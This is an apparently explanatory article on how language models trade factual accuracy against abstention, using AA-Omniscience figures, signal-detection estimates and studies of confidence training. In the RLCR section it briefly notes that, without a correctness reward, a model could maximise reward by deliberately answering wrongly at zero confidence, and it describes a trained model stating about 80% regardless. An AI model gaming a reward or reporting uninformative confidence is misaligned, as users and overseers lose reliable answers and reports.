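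## When newer models give fewer false answers, do they know more or decline more?

A newer model may give fewer false answers because it knows more facts, because it has become better at choosing which answers to withhold, or just because it declines more often. A count of false answers alone can't separate these causes, but counts of right, wrong and declined answers can rule some of them out.

Artificial Analysis, which tests language models independently of their developers, publishes such figures for a test called AA-Omniscience. The original 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value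 of coal coke to one decimal place. Models answer without tools, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses with these four grades, the three published measures are

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

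net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a).

The hallucination rate is easy to misread. A model that gets 90% of the questions right and 10% wrong has a rate of 100%, because it never declined a question it couldn't answer, while a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. The second model's net score is also 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

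Any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score determine the third. If accuracy A and hallucination rate h are written as fractions, the share of all questions answered wrongly is h(1 − A), and the net score is 100 × [A − h(1 − A)].

### A year of results

In November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led the net scores in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* in March 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the August edition. The last two rows below come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), as it stood around the start of November. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones using the formulas above.

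| Date | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | ≈49% | ≈−10 |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | ≈22% | 33 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | ≈63% | ≈22% | 43 |
| November 2026 (v1.1) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ≈69% | ≈22% | 46 |
| November 2026 (v1.1) | Gemini 4 Carbon | ≈59% | 11% | ≈5% | 54 |

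Some of the improvement clearly comes from knowing more. GPT-5 declined or only partly answered about 12% of the questions. Even if it had answered all of those correctly, its accuracy would have been 51%. Claude Fable 5 reached 65% on the original test, so at least 14 points of its lead must come from questions that GPT-5 attempted and got wrong.

Fable 5 also gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its hallucination rate was 13 points higher. It correctly answered questions that Gemini declined, which shrinks the rate's denominator without changing its numerator. Artificial Analysis (2026) likewise attributed Fable 5's lead mainly to accuracy. However, Fable 5's safety filters passed 9% of the questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the score partly reflects that model's performance.

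Version 1.1, from October 2026, removed saturated questions, so most models score lower on it. Fable 5.1's 68% therefore probably understates its gain over Fable 5. The hallucination rate should be easier to compare across versions because its formula excludes correct answers. If a model had answered all the removed questions correctly, its rate would stay the same.

Memorised test questions probably don't explain the gains. Jackson and colleagues published only a tenth of the original questions, and when version 1.1 launched, net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models.

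### Larger models answer more questions

Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy clearly rises with the number of parameters, but that larger models don't consistently have lower hallucination rates. In the March figures from Artificial Analysis, the Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters has higher accuracy than the one with 27 billion (31% against 21%), but also a higher hallucination rate (89% against 80%). The share of all questions answered wrongly is almost the same, at 61% for the larger model and 63% for the smaller. Most of the larger model's extra right answers therefore correspond to a fall in declined questions.

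The tradeoff is much worse between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. Accuracy rises from 8% to 19%, but wrong answers rise from 38% of all questions to 60%, so the larger model gives about two more wrong answers for each additional right one.

At the other extreme, MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate in the August table, at 1%. A model can have a rate that low without knowing much if it declines nearly every question it can't answer, and perhaps many that it can.

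The Llama pattern resembles what the 2024 *Nature* study behind Hicks's remark found in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Earlier models in these families often avoided a question or gave no usable answer. Later models avoided far fewer questions, but they gave wrong answers in place of many of the evasions. The people who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as right, whereas a refusal is easy to recognize, so the change was worse for users than it looks from the numbers alone.

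### Which answers did Gemini 3.1 Pro give up?

Some developers have since moved in the opposite direction. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy hardly changed (55.9% to 55.25%), while the hallucination rate fell from 90.9% to 49.9%. Right answers fell from 3,354 to 3,315 and wrong answers from 2,406 to 1,339. Declined questions and partial answers combined rose from 240 to 1,346.

Gemini 3 Pro gave 5,760 full answers, of which 58% were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 1,106 fewer full answers, but only 39 fewer right ones. Withholding 1,106 of Gemini 3 Pro's answers at random would have removed about 644 right ones, so greater caution alone, applied without regard to which answers were right, can't explain the change.

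Two other pairs of successive models in the same table are useful to compare: GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z AI, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

| Change of model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Fall in right answers | Expected fall if random | AUROC if knowledge was unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 3,354 to 3,315 | 2,406 to 1,339 | 39 | 644 | 0.93 |
| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 | 1,756 to 1,612 | 3,832 to 1,492 | 144 | 781 | 0.88 |
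| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 2,439 to 2,255 | 2,924 to 1,922 | 184 | 539 | 0.77 |

The last column assumes that the newer model would give the same answers as the older one and differs only in withholding more of them. For Gemini, it kept 98.8% of the right answers and 55.7% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ (the distance between the evidence for right and wrong answers, in standard deviations) of 2.13. If the evidence follows two equally wide bell curves,

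AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a proportion, so the AUROC is 0.93.

The assumption that knowledge stayed the same is doubtful. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had learned 300 new answers and withheld 339 that its predecessor got right, the totals would be the same, but the true discrimination would be much worse than 0.93. So whenever the newer model also knows more, the net fall in right answers understates how many it lost by declining.

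Gemini 3 Pro fully answered 96% of the questions, so its behaviour shows almost nothing about how well it could have chosen which ones to answer. This also makes it hard to credit the newer model with a new ability. If a tenth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 1,346 withheld answers would have been right, its d′ is 1.7. Gemini 3 Pro's d′ would also be 1.7 if four of its 240 withheld answers would have been right, but only 1.1 if 24 would have been. Whether discrimination improved or stayed the same therefore depends on 20 answers that Gemini 3 Pro withheld. Google may have given the newer model a better sense of its errors, or only trained it to act on a sense that the older model already had.

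### What is Gemini 4 Carbon withholding?

Gemini 4 Carbon combines a net score of 54 with a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy A must satisfy

A − 0.11(1 − A) = 0.54,

so A = 0.65/1.11, or about 59%. Wrong answers make up 11% of the remaining 41%, or about 5% of all questions. The model declined or only partly answered the other 37%.

To calculate d′, we also need to know how often the withheld answers would have been right. If 10% of them would have been, the model could have answered 62% of the questions correctly, and it answered 94% of those. It would have got the other 38% wrong, and it answered 12% of those. The table repeats the calculation for two other percentages, treating partial answers as withheld.

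| Withheld answers that would have been right | Accuracy if forced to answer | Share answered, when right | Share answered, when wrong | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 94% | 12% | 2.7 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 70% | 84% | 15% | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 54% | 78% | 75% | 21% | 1.5 | 0.85 |

The 54% row is hard to believe. Carbon would have to be able to answer 78% of the questions correctly, ten points more than the most accurate model in the table did, and to decline questions it would more likely get right than wrong. A value between 10% and 30% is more plausible, but only making Carbon answer the questions it declined could settle it.

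The AUROCs depend on the bell curves, but we can make a cruder estimate without them by treating every full answer as high confidence and every other response as low confidence. This gives an AUROC of 0.91 if 10% of the withheld answers would have been right, and 0.85 if 30% would have been. A finer confidence score from the same model should give an AUROC at least as high.

### How much knowledge does caution cost?

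These figures bear directly on Yona and colleagues' May 2026 argument for Claim B, that models have learned more facts without becoming better at recognising their errors. They conjecture that models may be unable to tell correct answers from errors well enough to eliminate hallucinations, and that developers therefore have to choose between letting models give wrong answers and having them withhold some correct ones.

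Their review of earlier work put AUROC mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one study they reviewed, which used agreement in meaning among sampled answers, AUROC averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. In another, it was 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies, where many facts are obscure.

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to show how many right answers are lost at such AUROC values when a model withholds answers to avoid errors. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, with an AUROC of 0.71, and adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. They then withheld answers that scored below a threshold, which they gradually raised. Cutting wrong answers from 25% of all questions to 5% also discarded 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85,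 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

The bell-curve formula gives nearly the same result. An AUROC of 0.71 corresponds to a d′ of 0.78. Keeping one wrong answer in five puts the threshold at z(0.2) = −0.84, which keeps Φ(0.78 − 0.84), or 48%, of the right answers. The loss therefore comes from weak discrimination rather than from how the scores were simulated.

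Yona and colleagues plotted real models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions that corrects duplicated sources and uneven topics in SimpleQA. Most frontier models rarely declined and made many errors. The models with fewer errors declined many more questions and got fewer right. No model combined high accuracy with few errors.

Gemini 4 Carbon comes closer to that empty corner, on a different set of questions. In the two more plausible cases, it gives up 6% to 16% of the right answers it could have given. With an AUROC of 0.85, the best in the range Yona and colleagues reviewed, a model that could answer 68% of the questions correctly would have to give up about 35% of its right answers to reduce its errors to Carbon's level. Its accuracy would then be 44%, compared with 59% for Carbon.

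The change from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro is less decisive. If the newer model had known no more than the older one, the same fall in wrong answers would have meant losing about 600 right answers at an AUROC of 0.71, or about 180 at 0.85. The actual net loss was 39, which would fit an AUROC of 0.85 if the newer model had also gained about 140 right answers, or 2.4 points of accuracy, from new knowledge. GPT-5.1's result fits within the range without any new knowledge.

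A frontier model in late 2026 therefore probably separates its right and wrong answers better than the earlier work suggests. The comparison is imperfect because the studies in the review used older models, such as GPT-4, and scored confidence signals that researchers had extracted, whereas Carbon was scored on its own decisions to answer or decline. AUROC also depends on the mix of questions. AA-Omniscience covers 42 very different topics, so Carbon could score well partly by distinguishing topics it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

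The evidence better supports the other half of Yona and colleagues' argument. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 reached the highest accuracies by knowing more, while wrong answers stayed at about 22% of all questions. Carbon has a higher net score but lower accuracy. Developers have made both kinds of progress, but not necessarily in the same model.

### Longer reasoning mostly changes willingness to answer

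Users can often set how much reasoning a model writes before it answers, and so change its behaviour without retraining it. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models answering three sets of factual questions without tools. Most of their prompts asked the model to answer only when it was sure.

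Reasoning could help a model recall more as well as make fewer errors. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 got 20.1% of the questions right and 24.5% wrong with minimal reasoning, and 41.4% right and 14.9% wrong with low reasoning. Qwen3-8B's errors also fell with reasoning, from 77.1% to 30.0%, but only because it declined more often, and its accuracy slipped from 3.8% to 3.3%.

Further reasoning rarely raised accuracy. The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens, and by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors at high effort, 95% were on questions it had declined at low effort. In one example, it went from "maybe in 2005" to near certainty about the same wrong date, inventing supporting details as it reasoned.

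Grok-3 mini, by contrast, made fewer errors with more reasoning. Of the SimpleQA questions it stopped answering incorrectly, it declined 93% and answered 7% correctly. These percentages partly reflect how rarely small models know the answers. If a model gives few right answers at low effort, few of its new errors at higher effort can replace right answers. Still, accuracy stayed roughly flat while error rates changed by many percentage points, which is what a change in willingness to answer would produce.

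Artificial Analysis' March figures show a better ratio of added right answers to added wrong ones for GPT-5.2. From its medium to its highest reasoning setting, right answers rose by 364 and wrong answers by 425. Nearly half of the additional answers were right, but the hallucination rate still rose from 61% to 80%.

Zhao and colleagues also prove that extra reasoning can't create knowledge. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers, and let I be the information that the trained model contains about the right one. However long it reasons, its chance of failing to give the right answer is at least

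1 − (I + ln 2)/ln m.

For a birthday the model has never seen, I is 0 and m is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since blind guessing fails more than 99% of the time, but it holds however much the model reasons or however many times it is sampled. Reasoning can help a model find a fact it has stored or decide whether to guess, but it can't supply a missing fact.

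Small changes in a prompt's wording can also greatly change how often a model answers. When told to answer only when sure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions, so Zhao and colleagues had to use different prompts for them. Two models' hallucination rates may therefore differ because the models respond differently to the same instruction.

### Better judgement or a different threshold?

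An experiment on AI agents separates the two more directly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, gave 17 models 263 pairs of tasks that require tools, such as changing a flight booking. Each pair contains a sound version of a task and a version with a flaw, such as contradictory instructions, that should make the agent stop and refuse or ask a question. They calculated d′ from how often a model stopped on flawed tasks and how often it stopped on sound ones. A positive criterion here means that the model leans towards acting.

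| Model | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 1.39 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.78 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with a strict prompt | 1.90 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.06 | 0.56 |

DeepSeek's newer model discriminates about as well as its predecessor but acts more readily. GPT-5.5 discriminates better than GPT-5.4 and also acts more readily, so counting only how often it stopped would understate the improvement. The paper also treats Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro as successive generations, but they belong to different product lines, so the difference between them may have little to do with age.

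The strict prompt told the model to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to stop if it found any. With this prompt, Gemini 3 Flash stopped on 75% of the flawed tasks, up from 44%, and its d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90, most of the way to Gemini 3.1 Pro's, even though its parameters hadn't changed. Some of the improvement may have come from the prompt, since whoever wrote it knew what kinds of flaw the tasks contained, but the model must already have been able to detect many of them. Claude Opus 4.7 became much more reluctant to act with the same prompt, but its d′ stayed at about 1.75, and the share of pairs it handled correctly fell from 59% to 51%.

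Spotting a contradiction in an instruction is a different skill from doubting a remembered date, so these values of d′ don't carry over to factual questions. But someone could apply the same method to factual questions by giving Gemini 3 Pro increasingly strict prompts on the original AA-Omniscience questions until its wrong answers fell to 1,339. If it still got about 3,300 right, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lower hallucination rate came from using an ability that the older model already had.

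## How much depends on how confidence is read out or trained?

A strict prompt or a better way of measuring confidence can bring out an ability that a model already had. Two confidence signals taken from the same models on the same questions can lead to opposite conclusions about how well calibrated the models are and how well they separate correct answers from errors.

### Three signals on the same questions

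The researchers behind *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* registered their hypotheses before testing five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Three of their six question sets test recall: popular subjects from PopQA, obscure subjects from PopQA, and SimpleQA. The other three are maths. They compared:

- stated confidence, in which the model chose one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea" and the researchers converted the label to a fixed probability
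- agreement among ten sampled answers
- a probe of the model's internal state before it answered, which they had trained to predict whether the ten answers would disagree.

All three signals were available for 842 test questions, 28% of which the models answered correctly.

| Signal | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
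| Probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the best ECE and agreement has the worst, but agreement has twice the resolution. Agreement also has the best Brier score, because it gains five times as much from better resolution as it loses from worse calibration.

These figures describe confidence after recalibration. When a signal barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, recalibration moves nearly every value towards the average success rate. This happened to stated confidence, which never exceeded 0.5 after recalibration in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set that supplied the 842 questions. Stated confidence has a low ECE for the same reason that Model A, which always gave 0.6, had an ECE of 0. Agreement among only ten samples is a coarse measure and often close to 0 or 1, which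 may explain its larger calibration error.

Even a resolution of 0.032 may overstate how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Because the researchers recalibrated each combination separately, the recalibrated values also reflect how hard each combination was. This is mainly why the correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 to 0.83 after recalibration. If accuracy varied across the ten combinations with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, knowing only which combination an answer came from would be enough to reach a resolution of 0.032.

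The 842 questions mix recall with maths, so these differences may be larger or smaller on factual questions alone. On the full test set, where each signal covered different questions, all three ECEs were between 0.036 and 0.043. The researchers had wrongly predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst.

### The wording of the request

The same models also gave their confidence in two other formats. In one, they gave a whole number from 0 to 100. In the other, they could answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If all three formats measured the same underlying confidence, the results should have risen and fallen together. The researchers had set 0.60 as the minimum rank correlation, but all three correlations were lower: 0.126 between numbers and labels, −0.069 between numbers and the choice to answer, and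 0.247 between labels and that choice.

The models' stated confidence hardly varied, which partly explains the low correlations. It was 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. Under the scoring rule, a model should answer rather than pass whenever its chance of being right exceeds two thirds, so a model that was really 90% sure would never pass. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90.

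### Better calibration with less information

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, split the Brier score for eight confidence methods, all applied to answers from a Google model with 2 billion parameters. About 98% of the questions came from SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer, so the experiment mainly tests reading. The model got 81% of the answers right. Four of the methods were:

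| Signal | ECE | Resolution | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the final layer | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Average log-probability of the answer | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Model's judgement of its answer in a separate prompt | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

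The probe had three times the ECE of stated confidence, but five times the resolution. It was underconfident, partly because its training gave less weight to correct answers. Platt scaling reduced the probe's ECE to 0.006 without changing its AUROC, and gave it the best Brier score of the eight. Platt scaling barely improved stated confidence.

The difference matters when someone wants to accept some answers without checking them. If the accepted answers had to be 95% accurate, they could accept 62% of all answers using the probe and 15% using log-probability. No threshold on stated confidence met the target. But the probe was trained on about 75,000 graded answers, while the other three methods had no such training.

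Small choices within one method also matter. The log-probability had an AUROC of 0.80 when Alves and Vermeersch averaged it over only the words of the answer, but 0.64 when they included the surrounding formatting and explanation.

The probe's advantage may not extend to answering from memory. On the 164 questions from TruthfulQA, which came without a passage, the probe had an AUROC of 0.62 and the model's separate judgement had an AUROC of 0.66, with widely overlapping confidence intervals.

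*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared confidence signals on factual multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Option probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among samples, hedging phrases and confidence stated as a number. The Qwen2.5 study ranked stated confidence first, probably because it recalibrated every signal. Terranova and colleagues also found that instruction training improved the calibration of stated confidence, but made option probabilities and agreement worse calibrated and better at discriminating.

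### Turning a proper score into a training target

Developers can also train a model to report better confidence, and a proper score is a natural target because honest probabilities earn the best expected score. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, study a reinforcement learning method called RLCR, which uses the reward

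R = z − (c − z)².

Here c is the confidence the model states, and z is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability q of being right, the expected reward is

q − (c − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (c − q)².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence c equals q, the probability that its answer is correct. The expected reward is then q², so the model also gains by choosing answers that are more likely to be correct. Without the first z, which rewards correctness, the model could earn the maximum reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) keep a separate reward for accuracy to prevent this.

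Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, turn the Brier score into a loss for ordinary fine-tuning. After the model answers, they read the probability wᵢ that it gives to each whole number i from 0 to 100 as its stated percentage. The loss is

Σ wᵢ(z − i/100)²,

and its expected value is Σ wᵢ(i/100 − q)² + q(1 − q). The model therefore does best by putting all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. If that chance is two thirds, it should state 67%.

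A proper score rewards both calibration and resolution, but calibration can be much easier to improve. A model that always states 0.95 and is right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.36. It can reduce this to 0.24 just by always stating 0.6. To reach Model B's score of 0.15, it would also have to state higher confidence for its right answers than for its wrong ones.

The ConfTuner results show how differently the two can improve. Li and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 answers to questions from HotpotQA, then tested it on TriviaQA:

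| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.190 | 0.039 | 0.602 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.430 | 0.355 | 0.622 | 0.766 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.372 | 0.174 | 0.508 | 0.739 |

Llama has by far the lowest ECE after training, but its AUROC rose the least. Qwen is still badly overconfident, but its confidence is now the most useful of the three models' for finding errors.

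### Why calibration can improve alone

Wang and colleagues suggest a reason why reinforcement learning may struggle to improve discrimination. Before training, three reasoning models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using the responses it happens to produce, so values that the model rarely states change slowly. If the model states value i with probability πᵢ, the push towards that value is

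πᵢ(uᵢ − ū),

where uᵢ is the expected reward for stating it and ū is the average reward.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states a confidence of 0.9 in 99% of its attempts and 0.3 in the rest. Training then pushes the model towards 0.3 only about a 25th as strongly as it would if the model stated each value half the time.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. In their final tests, however, the trained model discriminated better than the original, although the gain was much smaller outside maths. Average AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.82 on eight sets of maths problems, and from 0.66 to 0.69 on eight other sets, most of them factual questions.

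They then added supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sampled 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and 1 if the response was right, or 0 if it was wrong. If 40% of the responses were right, the right ones had a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. They also balanced the training data so that the model would be trained to state low and middling values.

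On the eight datasets outside maths, this stage alone improved calibration, cutting ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but made the model worse at recognising its errors, with AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.61. Adding RLCR afterwards lowered ECE to 0.18 and raised AUROC to 0.71.

Lowering every confidence can bring average confidence closer to accuracy without making errors easier to find. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, tested a temperature method called Thermometer on Qwen2.5 7B. Over five sets of factual questions, its ECE averaged 0.06, compared with 0.37 for stated confidence, but its AUROC was also lower, at 0.59 rather than 0.67. The temperature methods in the paper mostly set temperatures between 5 and 10. With two options, a temperature of 5 turns a confidence of 0.95 into 0.64 and one of 0.60 into 0.52.

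The paper's own method, EliCal, had an ECE of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.84. It first trains the model to predict how much its sampled answers will agree, which requires no answer key, and then adjusts the prediction using 1,000 questions with graded answers. Training on the 1,000 graded questions alone gave an ECE of 0.15 and an AUROC of 0.73.

### A real model that always states 80%

In CALIBER, a method from Finlay and colleagues, a model states its confidence twice. Before it reasons, the target is the share of its attempts at the question that succeed. After it answers, the target is whether that particular answer is right. The reward for each estimate is 1 minus the squared error. The researchers trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems and compared CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods.

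These are results for the 30-billion-parameter model, using the later confidence for CALIBER:

| Training | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | TriviaQA Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for confidence or accuracy | 0.137 | 0.609 | 0.298 | 0.597 | 0.300 |
| Accuracy only | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.418 | 0.509 | 0.418 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.183 | 0.495 | 0.269 |
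| COREA-lite | 0.039 | 0.787 | 0.183 | 0.868 | 0.197 |
| CALIBER | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.111 | 0.857 | 0.170 |

CoCA-lite, in which the model states its confidence only before reasoning, has almost the same ECE on maths as CALIBER. But its accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of about 80% on each of maths, TriviaQA, SimpleQA and a set of hard science questions, although its accuracy on these four tests ranges from 5% to 83%. The model must have stated about 80% nearly every time, which would also give its Brier scores on all four tests. It looks well calibrated on maths only because its accuracy there, 83%, is close to 80%.

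Finlay and colleagues describe how such a collapse can happen. Training relies on differences in reward between attempts at the same question. The target for confidence before reasoning is the same in every attempt, so the rewards for this early confidence hardly differ. CALIBER therefore begins with a stage that rewards only early confidence.

On TriviaQA, CoCA-lite and COREA-lite have the same ECE, yet one has no discrimination and the other has the best in the table. CALIBER's AUROC is 0.26 higher than the untrained model's, but its accuracy is only four points higher (57% against 53%), so the training mostly improved how the model reported its confidence. On SimpleQA, the CALIBER model still got only 5% of the questions right, and its Brier score was 0.214, far worse than the 0.047 it would have had by always stating 5% confidence.

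### Self-knowledge or a record of past results?

A model that learns to predict its own accuracy might be using its own knowledge, or it might have learned which kinds of question it usually gets right. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) found signs of both. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

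The correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.04 for the original models' stated numbers and 0.73 for the trained predictions. These results differ in both training and how confidence was read out, because the second figure comes from a probe added to the model.

Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a measure of how concentrated the model's answers were:

consistency = 1 − H/ln M,

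where H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over M options. If a model gives "Canberra" 0.97 and three other cities 0.01 each, its consistency is 0.88. It is also 0.88 if the model gives "Sydney" 0.97, although its accuracy falls from 0.97 to 0.01.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They never fell below 25%, the rate for blind guessing, even where the model almost always chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

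Yax and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested models on other subjects. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on new arithmetic problems, but tracked consistency on science and medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the less a question resembled the training data, the closer the prediction was to consistency.

Yax and colleagues call the use of consistency "first-person" metacognition, because it depends on the model's own answer probabilities. The "third-person" form is a record of how the model performs on familiar kinds of question, which an outside observer could also learn. Kadavath and colleagues found that a predictor built from one model could forecast another model's successes just as well, which fits the third-person form. Yax and colleagues didn't train an outside observer on the same questions, so their description of this form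 remains an interpretation.

The distinction may also explain part of EliCal's success. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine several facts, agreement among sampled answers had an AUROC of only 0.55, but EliCal reached 0.82 after training on 1,000 graded questions from several sets. With so few graded questions, EliCal probably improved this much by learning which kinds of question the model gets wrong. If so, what it learned may not help with new kinds of question, leaving only the first-person form. Neither form reliably detects confident mistakes on unfamiliar subjects.

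### What happens to comparisons between sizes

Ni and colleagues applied several signals to Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The AUROCs below are averages over the five sets of factual questions. The researchers used these test questions to decide when to stop training, so the AUROCs for trained predictions may be slightly too high.

| Signal | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, averaged over length | 0.648 | 0.684 | not reported |
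| Stated number | 0.672 | 0.718 | not reported |
| Agreement among samples | 0.736 | 0.739 | 0.746 |
| Prediction trained on 1,000 graded questions | 0.734 | 0.745 | 0.793 |
| EliCal with 1,000 graded questions | 0.844 | 0.833 | 0.844 |
| EliCal with over 560,000 graded questions | 0.865 | 0.861 | 0.871 |

Judged by stated confidence alone, the 14-billion-parameter model appears to recognise its errors better than the 7-billion one, which contradicts Claim B. Agreement and EliCal each show almost no change between the two models, as Claim B predicts. Information about errors may be about equally available in both models, with the larger one better at expressing it. But EliCal's nearly unchanged results don't establish this, because EliCal may mostly have learned which kinds of question each model gets wrong.

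Confidence training can reverse which of two models better separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. On TriviaQA, the stated confidence of Finlay and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.763 before training, compared with 0.597 for the 30-billion-parameter model. After training with CALIBER, the smaller model had an AUROC of 0.809 and the larger one 0.857. The two models have different architectures, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

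The choice of signal may also explain part of the gap between two earlier results for Llama 3.1 8B. Shen found AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.54 for the model's stated confidence, while Asaria and colleagues found 0.858 for its answer probabilities, though on different questions.

A trend in one confidence signal can therefore support or refute Claim B only for that signal. Stated confidence is the right signal for judging what a user can learn by asking the model. A claim about what the model could recognise requires comparing several signals on the same answers at every model size. Any predictor trained for this comparison should get the same number of graded examples for each model and be tested on kinds of question that were not in its training data.

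## Could sensitivity to plausibility pass for knowledge of truth?

High resolution doesn't prove that a model knows facts, because true answers tend to be more familiar than false ones. Suppose a test pairs the true answer to each question with one false answer, and the more familiar of the two is true 80% of the time. A model that could detect only familiarity could assign the more familiar answer a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. It would be perfectly calibrated, with a resolution of 0.09 out of a possible 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.80 for telling true answers from false ones.

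Such a model could improve with size. If a small model misjudged which answer was more familiar on a quarter of the questions and a larger one never did, accuracy would rise from 65% to 80% without either model learning any facts.

Different questions would reveal that both models judge answers by familiarity. If the two answers were equally familiar, AUROC would fall to 0.5, and if the familiar answer were always false, it would fall to 0. Li's questions about founding years come close to the first case, since few years are much more familiar than the rest. Other researchers have gone further by making false answers more plausible than true ones or by trying to cancel out the effect of plausibility.

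### Questions built on misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions are meant to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because its training text makes them likely. A larger model predicts that text better, so it should give more of these answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 with 350 million parameters answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative. The version with 175 billion parameters answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

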